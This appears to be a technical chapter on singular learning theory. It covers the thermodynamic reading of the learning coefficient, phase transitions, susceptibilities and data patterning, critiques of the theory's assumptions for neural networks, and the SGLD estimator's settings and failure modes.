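WBIC and the estimators built on it average the loss over a tempered posterior, which has the same form as the Gibbs distribution in statistical physics. Under the Gibbs distribution, a system at temperature $T$ is in state $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E(w)/T}$, where $E(w)$ is the state's energy. In the tempered posterior, the average loss corresponds to the energy and $n\beta$ to the inverse temperature. Someone who knows thermodynamics can therefore derive the estimator of λ and reason about phases without using blow-ups.

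### The dictionary

*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) gives a dictionary between the two subjects. The version here adds the factor β.

| Statistical physics | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|
| State | Parameter $w$ |
| Energy | Average loss $L_n(w)$ |
| Inverse temperature $1/T$ | $n\beta$ |
| Partition function | Marginal likelihood |
| Gibbs distribution | Posterior |
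| Quenched disorder | The dataset |

More data corresponds to a lower temperature. With few data points, many parameters remain plausible, just as a hot system visits many states. Quenched disorder is randomness that stays fixed while the system's state changes, such as the positions of impurities in a metal.

Authors define some terms differently. In physics, the free energy is $-T\log Z$, where $Z$ is the partition function, while Watanabe's is $-\log Z$. LaMont and Wiggins call the prior the density of states, and their learning coefficient γ equals 2λ. In Watanabe's proof, the density of states is $v'(\varepsilon)$, the prior mass per unit of loss.

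### λ as a heat capacity

Ignore the disorder for now and measure energy from its minimum, so that the energy is $K$. When $m=1$, the volume law says that the density of states near the minimum is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The partition function is then

$$Z\propto\int_0^\infty\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-\varepsilon/T}\,d\varepsilon\;\propto\;T^{\lambda}=(n\beta)^{-\lambda}.$$

The mean energy is $T^2\,\frac{d}{dT}\log Z=\lambda T$, or $\lambda/(n\beta)$. The heat capacity, the rate at which the mean energy rises with temperature, is therefore λ. So Furman and Lau compare estimating λ to measuring a heat capacity by molecular dynamics, where one simulates the system's motion and averages its energy.

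For a regular model this is the equipartition theorem, which gives each quadratic direction a mean energy of $T/2$. With $d$ such directions, $\lambda = d/2$. A direction in which the energy grows as $w^p$ has a mean energy of $T/p$, so a $w^4$ direction contributes $1/4$ to $\lambda$.

The general theorem says that the average of $w_i\,\partial E/\partial w_i$ is $T$ for every coordinate that the energy confines. It reproduces the answer for the cusp, $K=(a^2-b^3)^2$, in two lines. Differentiating shows that

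$$3a\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial a}+2b\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial b}=12K .$$

Averaging both sides gives $3T+2T=12\langle K\rangle$, so $\langle K\rangle=\frac5{12}T$ and λ = 5/12, as the three blow-ups found.

The theorem needs the condition "that the energy confines". For $K=a^2b^4$ on a square, applying the theorem to $b$ gives the correct value, λ = ¼, but applying it to $a$ gives ½. The second value is wrong because most of the posterior lies near the line $b=0$, where $a$ ranges freely up to the edge of the square, and the edge adds a term that the theorem omits.

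Heat capacities vary with temperature, and so does the measured λ. For $a^2b^2$ on the square, where $m=2$, the heat capacity at $n\beta=10{,}000$ is 0.40 rather than ½. A very shallow direction such as $10^{-6}w^2$ contributes almost nothing until $n\beta$ reaches about a million, and it contributes ½ well beyond that. LaMont and Wiggins compare a similar loss of heat capacity to the way degrees of freedom freeze out in physical systems, and speculate that this loss explains why some models with many parameters predict unusually well.

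One can also measure the heat capacity without a sampler. *Learning Capacity* (2023) defines it through the rate at which the test loss falls as the training set grows. If the average test loss after training on $n$ examples is a constant plus $\lambda/n$, then with $\lambda = 100$, going from 10,000 to 20,000 examples should lower the loss by 0.005.

Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, identifies the heat capacity with ν instead of λ. The proof replaces the sum of the log likelihoods' variances with the variance of their sum. As we saw with WAIC, these differ even when estimating a normal mean, so the identity fails there.

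### A phase transition between two solutions

Ice has a lower energy than water, but water has many more available states. Ice forms below the melting point, where the difference in energy matters more, and water forms above it, where the difference in the number of states matters more. The energy jumps at the melting point, so melting is a first-order transition.

A model with two solutions behaves the same way. The solution with lower loss and higher λ corresponds to ice, the simpler one corresponds to water, and adding data corresponds to lowering the temperature. In the earlier example, with a loss gap of 0.01 and a λ gap of 5, the two free energies are equal when $n/\log n=500$, or at about 4,200 data points, if we ignore the bounded terms.

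Near the crossing, each new data point changes the log odds by about 0.009, so the jump is spread over about 500 data points, over which the odds go from 9 to 1 for the simpler solution to 9 to 1 against it. The disorder has a larger effect. If the better solution reproduces the true distribution, the gap in total loss between the two solutions varies by about 9 between datasets, which can move the crossing by a thousand data points either way.

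The heat capacity equals λ only within one phase. At the crossing, a sampler that moved freely between the two solutions would give a loss variance corresponding to a heat capacity of about 340, although λ is only 5 for one and 10 for the other. An estimator of λ therefore has to stay near one solution.

### The toy model of superposition

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues worked out phases and transitions this way for the network whose weight vectors form a pentagon or a hexagon. The network has 18 parameters, and only one of its six inputs is nonzero at a time.

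The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher than the pentagon's, but its loss is lower, at 0.0482 against 0.0687. From these numbers alone, the predicted crossing is at $n/\log n=73$, or about 445 data points. Chen and colleagues also included a constant from the prior. The hexagon has larger weights, so a standard normal prior adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's, which moves the predicted crossing to 601. They then sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and classified each draw by its polygon. The posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 data points. Below 400, the classification was too uncertain to test the theory.

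The paper writes the model's density with a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but its loss omits the ½. The agreement holds only if the sampler also omitted it, because including it would halve the loss gap and put the predicted crossing at about 1,300.

Runs of stochastic gradient descent plateaued at the same kinds of polygon, and the estimated λ rose when the loss dropped. Several runs went from a square to a pentagon, but none went from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the training set had 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon.

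Chen and colleagues note that a high barrier or a large distance between two regions can prevent gradient descent from following the posterior. They therefore propose only a one-way link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which states that whenever training jumps between two phases, the posterior also has a transition between them at some sample size. Their calculations support this for most of the jumps they saw. For two jumps between variants of the square, the predicted sample sizes are so small that the answer depends on the constants, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

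Later tests of the analogy have had mixed results. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, meaning they first memorised the training data and only later generalised. The change in free energy was related to the delay in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. In the toy model of superposition, the sign of the relationship depended on the method of detecting transitions. These results are not very surprising, because the hypothesis comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier and not on the difference in free energy between the start and the end. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

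Physicists usually describe a phase by an order parameter, a quantity such as magnetisation that takes different values in different phases. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses this approach to study a small attention network that learns to copy. With standard softmax attention, networks sampled from the posterior attend uniformly to their input until there are about 300 training sequences. They then switch directly to copying, and the loss drops abruptly. With linear attention, there is an extra phase in between.

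### Susceptibilities

A physicist can also study a system by pushing it slightly and measuring the response. The magnetic susceptibility of a material, for example, measures how much its magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. For a neural network, the push is a small change in the training data.

Suppose we replace a fraction $h$ of the data distribution with data from some other source. The loss becomes $L+h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. Let $\phi(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the parameters. Differentiating its posterior average with respect to $h$ gives

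$$\chi=\frac1{n\beta}\left.\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh}\right|_{h=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi,\Delta L\right].$$

The covariance is over the original posterior, so one set of draws gives the response to any change in the data.

Suppose the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean $w$, the true mean is 0, and we mix in a fraction $h$ of data with mean 1. Then $\Delta L=\frac12-w$. With a flat prior, the susceptibility of $w$ is its posterior variance, $1/(n\beta)$, and the posterior mean rises by exactly $h$. If the model's mean is $w^2$ instead, the Fisher information at the best parameter is zero, but the same formula applies without a resolution of singularities. The posterior average of $w^2$ then rises by only about $0.27h$ for very small $h$.

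In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this to a language model with three million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each head they took φ to be the loss when only that head's weights vary, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the head's local learning coefficient changes with the data. They sampled near the trained weights with Langevin dynamics and computed a susceptibility for every head and every sampled token. The main patterns in the resulting matrix separated the induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, from the other heads. In one layer, however, the largest pattern accounted for 99% of the variance, so the distinctions between heads came from the remaining 1%.

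Researchers have since used the same measurements in several ways:

- *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the tokens' susceptibilities at successive points in training, and finds similar maps for four models trained from different random seeds.
- Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens in Pythia-14M, a small public language model, into 510 interpretable clusters. Half of them matched features that sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool, had found.
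- *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes the measurements to networks trained on data from physics, with the loss on some dataset as φ throughout.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. They choose a change inside the network and solve for the data reweighting that should produce it. In the three-million-parameter model, giving zero weight to the tokens most tied to induction almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and quadrupling those tokens' weight made the heads form sooner.

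Their second experiment used λ directly. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets on data that also fitted a simpler rule, that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Adding strings chosen to raise λ for the nested solution made all 100 retrained models learn the simpler rule. Another set of strings, meant to raise λ for the equal-count solution, lowered it for both solutions, and more for the nested one. More models learned nesting, as intended, but not for the reason the design assumed. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order formula. They also say it is a hypothesis, not a theorem, that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours.

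The largest test so far is on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the 74,508 training pairs of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and retrained it, aiming to stop it preferring long, heavily formatted answers. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on test questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and fell by 14.0 points where the better answer did. Overall accuracy barely changed. On easy cases of safety-related questions that the model should answer, accuracy fell by 44 points. They traced this drop largely to a small group of training pairs whose rejected answer was a short refusal.

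A susceptibility describes a sampled posterior around one set of weights. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that this is different from describing what the network does when training continues, and that the framework doesn't address whether the response is reproducible. Retraining the network, as in the patterning experiments, tests the prediction directly.

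### What the physics does not prove

The physical route gives estimators of λ, a way to think about competing solutions, and susceptibilities. It assumes the volume law, and cannot prove that law or the rationality of λ without resolution of singularities. Wang and colleagues say that even the proof that one can estimate susceptibilities consistently from a finite dataset, which they credit to Elliott and Murfet, uses ideas from singular learning theory. Dmitry Vaintrob, who co-wrote the modular addition study, has argued, however, that the quantities people measure in networks are thermodynamic and need not come from singularities.

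Physics also doesn't give exact values for singular models. For the two-component mixture, equipartition gives ¾ once we know that $K$ is comparable to $u^2+v^4$, but finding those coordinates and proving the comparison takes algebra. Sampling can't replace the algebra because it gives only an approximate value. For the cusp, the correction to 5/12 shrinks only as $(n\beta)^{-1/12}$, a factor that is still 0.46 at $n\beta=10{,}000$.

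Without the assumption, the quantity being estimated may not exist. For example, $e^{-1/w^2}$ has no learning coefficient, but a sampler would still give a heat capacity of about 0.06 at $n\beta=10^4$ and 0.03 at $10^8$, and the value would keep falling towards zero as the temperature dropped.

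## Checking the theorems' assumptions against a neural network

A sampler returns a heat capacity for $e^{-1/w^2}$ even though that function has no learning coefficient. So a plausible estimate of λ for a network is no evidence that the theorems apply to it, and one has to check their assumptions separately.

| Assumption | Where the theory uses it | What breaks it in deep learning | Repair | What remains difficult |
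|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters lie in a closed, bounded region | Finitely many charts; uniform limit of the noise | Weights can grow without limit | Cut off large weights, or use a prior that decays quickly | Losses with no finite minimum |
| $K$ is analytic | Hironaka's theorem | ReLU has a kink | Smooth activations; comparison with an analytic function | Regions where units are inactive |
| The model contains the truth | Dividing the noise by $u^k$ | No network generated the data | Relatively finite variance | Verifying it for a given network |
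| Samples are independent | Law of large numbers, central limit theorem | Neighbouring tokens depend on each other | Count documents instead of tokens | Documents that overlap or repeat |
| $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows | Ignoring the bounded remainder | Networks have millions of parameters or more | Bounds for finite $n$ | The size of the remainder |
| The learner is an exact posterior | Every theorem about learning | Engineers use gradient descent | Analyse noisy gradient descent directly | Whether training follows the posterior |
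| The parameter is a local minimum | Definition of the local coefficient | Checkpoints are often near saddles | A two-sided volume | Finding the right definition |

### Unbounded weights and kinks

The proof needs the weights to lie in a bounded region, so that finitely many charts cover the region and the largest value of the noise is finite. One can usually exclude very large weights, unless the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, as cross-entropy does when the labels contain no randomness.

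Suppose the label is always 1 and the model gives it probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. Then $K=\log(1+e^{-w})$, which is positive for every finite $w$. With a standard normal prior, the share of parameters with $K\le\varepsilon$ falls from about $2\times10^{-6}$ at $\varepsilon=10^{-2}$ to about $2\times10^{-20}$ at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$. The share falls faster than any power of $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ does not exist. If we restrict the weight to $w\le 10$, the best parameter is the boundary point $w=10$. The loss rises linearly as $w$ decreases from 10, which gives $\lambda=1$. A language model is less likely to have this problem, because the next word is usually uncertain and infinite confidence would raise the loss.

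Analyticity fails for ReLU networks, but $K$ averages over inputs and is smoother than the network. Take a single unit $\max(0,x-w)$ with inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$, noise of variance 1 and true value $w=0$. Integrating gives

$$K=\tfrac14w^2-\tfrac16w^3\ \ (w>0),\qquad K=\tfrac14w^2-\tfrac1{12}w^3\ \ (w<0).$$

The third derivative jumps at zero, so $K$ is not analytic. But it lies between $w^2/12$ and $w^2/3$, so λ = ½ by comparison.

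Comparison does not help when the unit is inactive. If the true function is zero, the same unit has $K=(1-w)^3/12$ for $w$ between −1 and 1, and $K=0$ for $w\ge1$, because no input reaches the threshold. With a uniform prior on $[-2,2]$, a quarter of the prior has zero loss, so λ = 0. This cannot happen with a nonconstant analytic $K$, because an analytic function that vanishes on an interval vanishes everywhere.

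The LessWrong post *My impression of singular learning theory* objects more generally that treating a network as analytic is a much stronger idealisation than treating it as smooth, because an analytic function's values on a small open set determine it everywhere. Approximating a network by an analytic function doesn't obviously help, because two functions can be uniformly close and have different singularities. Many transformers avoid the kink itself by using smooth activations such as GELU.

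### Truth outside the model, and dependent data

Nobody expects a network to contain the exact distribution of English text. Watanabe's 2018 book assumes only relatively finite variance, a weaker condition that allows the truth to lie outside the model. The earlier example with means $(w,\,1-w^2/2)$ violates this condition because the ratio of $\mathbb E[f^2]$ to $\mathbb E[f]$ is about $8/w^2$, which grows without bound as $w$ approaches 0. The ratio is 800 at $w=0.1$ and 80,000 at $w=0.01$. For a model that contains the truth, it tends to 2.

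Computing this ratio at points closer and closer to a trained network's weights is possible in principle but difficult, because $f$ compares each parameter with the best one, and training stops somewhere near a minimum of the training loss. If the trained weights are used as the reference instead, the average of $f$ can even be negative at nearby points.

The obvious way to handle dependent data is to treat each document as one sample. If every document has 1,000 tokens, this multiplies $K$ by a constant factor and leaves λ unchanged. It also changes $\lambda\log n$ by $6.9\lambda$, which falls within the theorem's bounded remainder.

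Ignoring dependence does more damage to the prediction formula. Suppose someone estimating a normal mean copies each measurement four times and treats the copies as new data. The free energy still grows as $\frac12\log n$, but the expected generalisation error is $2/n$ instead of $\frac1{2n}$, because there are only $n/4$ real measurements. Text repeats itself less exactly, so its effective sample size is harder to find.

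### Vaintrob's objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob agrees that for any fixed network, Watanabe's formula is right once the sample size $n$ is large enough. But he doubts, for two reasons, that the theorems describe any network at a realistic $n$.

One problem is that the formula requires an exact singularity. Researchers usually replace a network's true loss $L$ with an idealised loss that has a recognisable singularity. The two differ slightly, for example because sigmoids only approximate a polynomial, or because the network uses a discrete Fourier transform and the idealisation a continuous one. Loss functions with a nontrivial singularity form a set of measure zero, so almost any small discrepancy removes the singularity. As $n$ goes to infinity, the formula should then give the answer for an ordinary quadratic bowl. The exceptions are directions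 that the architecture leaves free for every function, which Vaintrob calls "gauge" and expects to be few.

The number of gauge directions depends on the architecture. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights and one scaling freedom per hidden unit. If there are no other freedoms, removing these lowers half the parameter count only from 39,700 to 39,650. In a linear network with two 10×10 matrices, half of the 200 directions are gauge. Graziani has a result for polynomial networks that fits Vaintrob's picture. At certain singular points of the set of functions, which no smaller network produces, λ equals half the difference between the parameter count and the dimension of the symmetry group, although one would expect it to be lower.

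Vaintrob's other reason is dimension. The theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters as $n$ grows, and in the worst case the required $n$ is exponential in some power of that number. This is plausible given the earlier example of a product of twenty 10×10 matrices with zero truth, which has 2,000 parameters and an exact singularity. There, λ is 27.5 and $m$ is 101, so the $\log\log n$ term falls to a tenth of the $\lambda\log n$ term only when $\log n$ is about 191, or $n\approx10^{83}$.

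He concedes that worst cases often don't occur, and asks at which scales some singular loss predicts the behaviour of Bayesian learning. He thinks there is no such scale for two realistic problems.

His first counterexample is modular addition with squared-error loss, taken from a physics paper that analyses grokking with mean field theory, which describes a large number of neurons by the distribution of a single one. To leading order, each neuron's incoming weights are an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and the network's outputs are approximately right because the errors of many neurons average out. The free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, computed by numerical integration, and does not come from the volume near any singularity. The corresponding coefficient need not be rational, whereas Watanabe's λ must be. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm the mean field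 prediction, and that it should hold, under some idealisation, until $n$ is exponential in the number of neurons.

The second example is factorising a weight matrix $W$ into two smaller ones, a simplified version of the LoRA method for adapting large models. Here the free energy depends only on the singular values of $W$. Watanabe's asymptotic formula assumes that some of them are exactly zero and that $n$ is much larger than $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the smallest nonzero singular value. In real weight matrices, most of the singular values roughly follow a power law, $s_i\approx i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no gap between the large and the small ones. Vaintrob says that setting the values below a cutoff to zero gives the wrong free energy at leading order and even the wrong power law. The post omits that calculation, so this example is weaker evidence than modular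 addition.

He regards the experiments on susceptibilities and λ as sound measurements in statistical mechanics. In a later post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, he also credits the theory with correcting an older view that Hessian eigenvalues determine everything about learning.

### A crossing that is almost there

Defenders of the theory reply that when a loss is only close to singular, the nearby singularity still determines the posterior at realistic sample sizes. They add that physicists routinely use asymptotic expansions in the same way, and that only experiments can show where an expansion is accurate.

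We can test both positions on the crossing from earlier with a small quadratic term added:

$$K=a^2b^2+\delta(a^2+b^2),\qquad -1\le a,b\le1 .$$

For any positive δ, however small, the origin is the only best parameter and the Hessian there is invertible, so λ jumps from ½ to 1, as Vaintrob says.

The volume changes much more gradually. The extra term is at most $2\delta$, so it has little effect when ε is well above δ. When ε is below δ, the extra term cuts off the arms of the cross at a distance of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ from the origin. The region becomes a disc of that radius, with area $\pi\varepsilon/\delta$, only when $a^2b^2$ is negligible throughout it. This requires $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$ to be well below ε, so ε must be below about $\delta^2$.

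The table gives the slope of the volume on logarithmic axes, which is the exponent one would measure at that tolerance.

| Tolerance ε | Matching $n$ | Slope for $a^2b^2$ | Slope with $\delta=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^4$ | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^6$ | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^8$ | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| $10^{-10}$ | $10^{10}$ | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{12}$ | 0.47 | 0.92 |
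| $10^{-14}$ | $10^{14}$ | 0.47 | 1.00 |

With ten thousand data points, the defenders are right, because the free energies with and without the extra term differ by at most 0.02. The regular formula is useless at that size. It gives 78.5 for the integral of $e^{-nK}$ over the prior, which is an average of numbers that are at most 1. The regular formula holds beyond about $10^{12}$ data points, and between about $10^6$ and $10^{12}$ neither exponent is right.

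By the same argument, any two losses that differ by at most η everywhere have free energies that differ by at most $n\eta$. This answers part of the objection to analytic approximations, since a uniformly close approximation has nearly the same free energy at moderate $n$, even though closeness does not determine λ. A singular idealisation therefore gives nearly the right free energy while $n$ is well below $1/\eta$, but $n$ must also be large enough for the idealisation's own asymptotic formula to be accurate. Both conditions are easy to meet together for $a^2b^2$ if η is tiny, but for the twenty matrices they would require η to be well below $10^{-83}$.

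The reply also depends on a gap between the large and small terms in the loss, and a power law has no gap. For example, a model with a million parameters, $K=\sum_i w_i^2/i^2$ and a uniform prior on $[-1,1]$ for each parameter is regular, with λ = 500,000. Its heat capacity is about $0.74\sqrt{n\beta}$ over a very wide range of $n\beta$, which gives 74 at $n\beta=10^4$ and 740 at $10^6$. Because the heat capacity keeps growing across this range, it has no stable value that could be called an effective λ.

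Counting only the directions above a cutoff doesn't fix the calculation. At $n\beta=10^4$, 100 directions have a coefficient $1/i^2$ of at least $1/(n\beta)$, so counting 1/2 for each gives λ = 50. Those directions actually contribute 43, and the directions below the cutoff, which this count treats as free, contribute another 31.

Every number in this example comes from the curvatures alone, so an estimate of λ can look interesting even if it contains nothing beyond the Fisher information. This matters for large models, where, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), researchers had not separated the estimated coefficient from the Fisher information and had no independently identified mechanism to check it against.

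The estimate's variation with temperature is therefore itself informative. A comment on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* cites work on this by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet, in which the sampler responds to an effective loss that omits the finer details. This moves the theory closer to Vaintrob's position, because the quantity of interest becomes a curve over scales, and the theorem's λ is only the limit of that curve.

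### Gradient descent in place of the posterior

Even if a neural network met every condition on the model, the theorems would describe its posterior, and nobody trains large networks by sampling from a posterior. Researchers handle this difference in several ways.

Some papers assume that training resembles Bayesian learning and test the predictions that follow. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) does this for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and "conjecturally related" to the stages of ordinary training.

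Other papers assume less. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* defines a "local Bayesian model" around each checkpoint and studies the network by using the posterior to examine the loss nearby. Gradient descent only has to supply the checkpoint, so the method can be used even if training never follows the posterior. In that case, however, it gives no reason to expect training to prefer a small λ.

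A third option is to use a theorem that does not assume Bayesian learning. The covering-number bound of Muta and Imaizumi applies to any method that ends up near a global minimum. It still assumes an analytic loss and a realisable true distribution, and it does not explain why a method would reach a neighbourhood with a small λ.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, addresses that last question directly. The setting is the equation

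$$dX_t=-\beta\nabla V(X_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_t ,$$

where $V$ is a nonnegative analytic loss, $B$ is Brownian motion and the process starts at a point where $V=0$. It models gradient descent with learning rate $1/\beta$ and equally strong noise in every direction. As β grows, the process can only move along the zero set. Larsson divides this set into strata, each consisting of the points with the same local λ and $m$.

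In the example $a^2b^4$, the local coefficient is ½ on the line $a=0$ and ¼ on the line $b=0$. A process that starts on $a=0$, away from the crossing, jitters rapidly across the line. The same sideways movement raises $a^2b^4$ less where the valley is wider, and the valley widens towards the crossing. The process therefore drifts that way on average, at a speed of $2/|b|$, which grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero. When it reaches the crossing, it switches to the line $b=0$ and, in the limit, stays there.

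For $a^2b^2$, where the lines are equally singular, the process drifts at speed $1/|a|$ or $1/|b|$, depending on the line, and stops where the lines cross, the point with $m=2$. Starting from a distance of ½ with a learning rate of 0.001, half the runs would reach the crossing within about 90,000 steps.

For a general analytic loss, Larsson proves that a rescaled energy functional, which determines the process, converges on each stratum. The limiting process can leave a stratum only by leaving the region under study or by reaching a more singular stratum. Weight decay adds a drift along the stratum and leaves the rest of the result intact. This is the most direct mathematical support so far for the idea that noisy training seeks out singular solutions, but several steps separate it from a real network:

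- Larsson does not prove that the process itself converges, or that the pieces on different strata join into a single process. The account of the two examples is heuristic at those points.
- $V$ is the loss on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's λ belongs to the loss on the true distribution. A very singular point of the training loss could still generalise badly.
- The noise is equal in every direction. In plain stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the minibatches. If every training example has zero loss, every minibatch gradient is also zero, and the process would not move along the zero set at all.
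- The proof needs an analytic loss, so it excludes ReLU networks.

The experimental evidence is also partial. In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, training got stuck at pentagons when the posterior had already moved to hexagons. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* says that the general connection between posterior transitions and training stages "remains to be understood".

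### Checkpoints at saddles

The local learning coefficient is undefined at a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions, yet training can spend most of its time near saddles. Levine illustrates this with the two-layer linear network, whose training by gradient descent Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly. With suitable small starting weights, the network learns each singular value $s$ of the target separately. The learned value $a$ follows

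$$\tau\dot a=2a(s-a),$$

so it stays near zero for a time of about $\frac{\tau}{2s}\log\frac s{a_0}$, where $a_0$ is its starting value, and then rises quickly to $s$. If the singular values are 1 and ½ and $a_0=10^{-6}$, the network learns the first at time $6.9\tau$ and the second at $13.1\tau$. In between it sits near a saddle, where it has learned only the larger one.

Levine's open problem "Opposing staircases" is to define a version of λ that makes sense at these saddles, compute it for the linear network, and prove or refute that it rises by a step each time the loss drops by a step. A proof would connect Watanabe's trade-off between loss and complexity to gradient descent in at least one model.

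Levine mentions a candidate that measures the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For the linear network, this candidate cannot give a climbing staircase. Near any saddle, the loss takes values both above and below the saddle's, so it equals the saddle's value along a surface of dimension $d-1$. The loss changes at a limited rate, so the points within ε of that value include a layer around the surface, and the layer's thickness is at least proportional to ε. The exponent is therefore never more than 1, however many parameters the network has.

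In the two-layer linear network, the exponent is exactly 1 at every saddle on the staircase. With 2×2 matrices and a target of rank 2, the exponent is 1 at the start, 1 when the network has learned one singular value, and 2 at the minimum. With one unit and a target $s$, the loss is $\frac12(ab-s)^2$, and the exponent falls from 1 at the origin to ½ at the minimum.

An alternative is to treat the function the network computes at the saddle as if it were the truth, and use the coefficient for that truth. For the 2×2 network, the reduced-rank formula then gives 3/2, 2 and 2, so the coefficient rises on the first step and stays level on the second. This definition ignores the actual target, though, and there is no obvious way to apply it to a network whose formula is unknown.

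The sampling estimator runs at any parameter, so it returns a number at a saddle whether or not a definition exists. Levine suggests running it along a simulated staircase as a first check on any proposed definition.

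## Running the sampling estimator and spotting its failures

The sampling estimator can be wrong even at an exact minimum of a network that meets the theorems' assumptions. The sampler has six main settings, and a wrong choice of almost any of them can still give a plausible value.

### The estimator and its settings

Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient at a trained parameter $w^*$ by

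$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\bigl(\langle L_n(w)\rangle-L_n(w^*)\bigr),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

The angle brackets average over a tempered posterior with an extra term that holds $w$ near $w^*$:

$$p(w)\propto\exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac\gamma2\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

The first part of the exponent gives the posterior that WBIC uses. The second pulls $w$ toward $w^*$ and replaces the small ball in the definition of the local coefficient. Watanabe's theorem on WBIC makes the estimator unbiased as $n$ grows if the ball is kept, but Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient stays the same after the replacement, for suitable values of γ.

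To draw from this posterior, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts at $w^*$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac\varepsilon2\Bigl(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\Bigr)+\sqrt\varepsilon\,\eta_t .$$

Here $L_m$ is the average loss on a minibatch of $m$ examples, ε is now the step size, and $\eta_t$ is a new vector of standard normal numbers drawn at each step. The sampler discards the early steps, called the burn-in, and averages $L_m(w_t)$ over the rest. It already computes these losses to get the gradients, so averaging them requires no extra loss evaluations.

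| Setting | Role | If too small | If too large | Values in Lau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | How far each step moves | The chain explores too little, and $\hat\lambda$ is too low | Numerical error raises $\hat\lambda$, then the chain diverges | $2\times10^{-8}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| Localisation γ | Strength of the spring | The chain can drift to other solutions | The spring hides the shape of the loss | 1 or 100 |
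| Inverse temperature β | How much extra loss the chain accepts | The chain samples far from the minimum | Small errors in $L_n(w^*)$ swamp the estimate | $1/\log n$ |
| Batch size $m$ | Accuracy of each gradient | Gradient noise heats the chain | More computation | 32 to 2,048 |
| Chain length | Time to spread out | $\hat\lambda$ is too low | More computation | 200 to 50,000 steps |
| Number of chains | Repeats with fresh noise | The spread stays hidden | More computation | up to 20 |

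### A bowl with three curvatures

A quadratic loss shows how the settings interact, because we can solve the sampler's behaviour exactly. Suppose a direction has curvature $h$, so that the loss along it is $\frac12hw^2$, and write $P=n\beta h+\gamma$. With full-data gradients, after $t$ steps this direction contributes about

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{P}\cdot\frac1{1-\varepsilon P/4}\cdot\bigl(1-e^{-\varepsilon Pt}\bigr)$$

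to $\hat\lambda$. The correct contribution is ½. The first fraction after the ½ is the effect of the spring, the second is the numerical error from the finite step size, and the last factor is the effect of stopping the chain early. If $\varepsilon P$ exceeds 4, the chain diverges.

The next example has 300 parameters, with 100 each at curvature 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. The model is regular, so λ = 150, with 50 from each group. With a million data points, $n\beta$ is about 72,400. The table gives the estimate for γ = 1, averaged over the last 5,000 steps of a 50,000-step chain.

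| Step size | $h=1$ | $h=0.01$ | $h=0.0001$ | $\hat\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 50 | 15 | 0 | 65 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 50 | 48 | 2 | 100 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 51 | 50 | 14 | 115 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 61 | 50 | 43 | 154 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 78 | 50 | 44 | 172 |
| $10^{-4}$ | diverges | | | |

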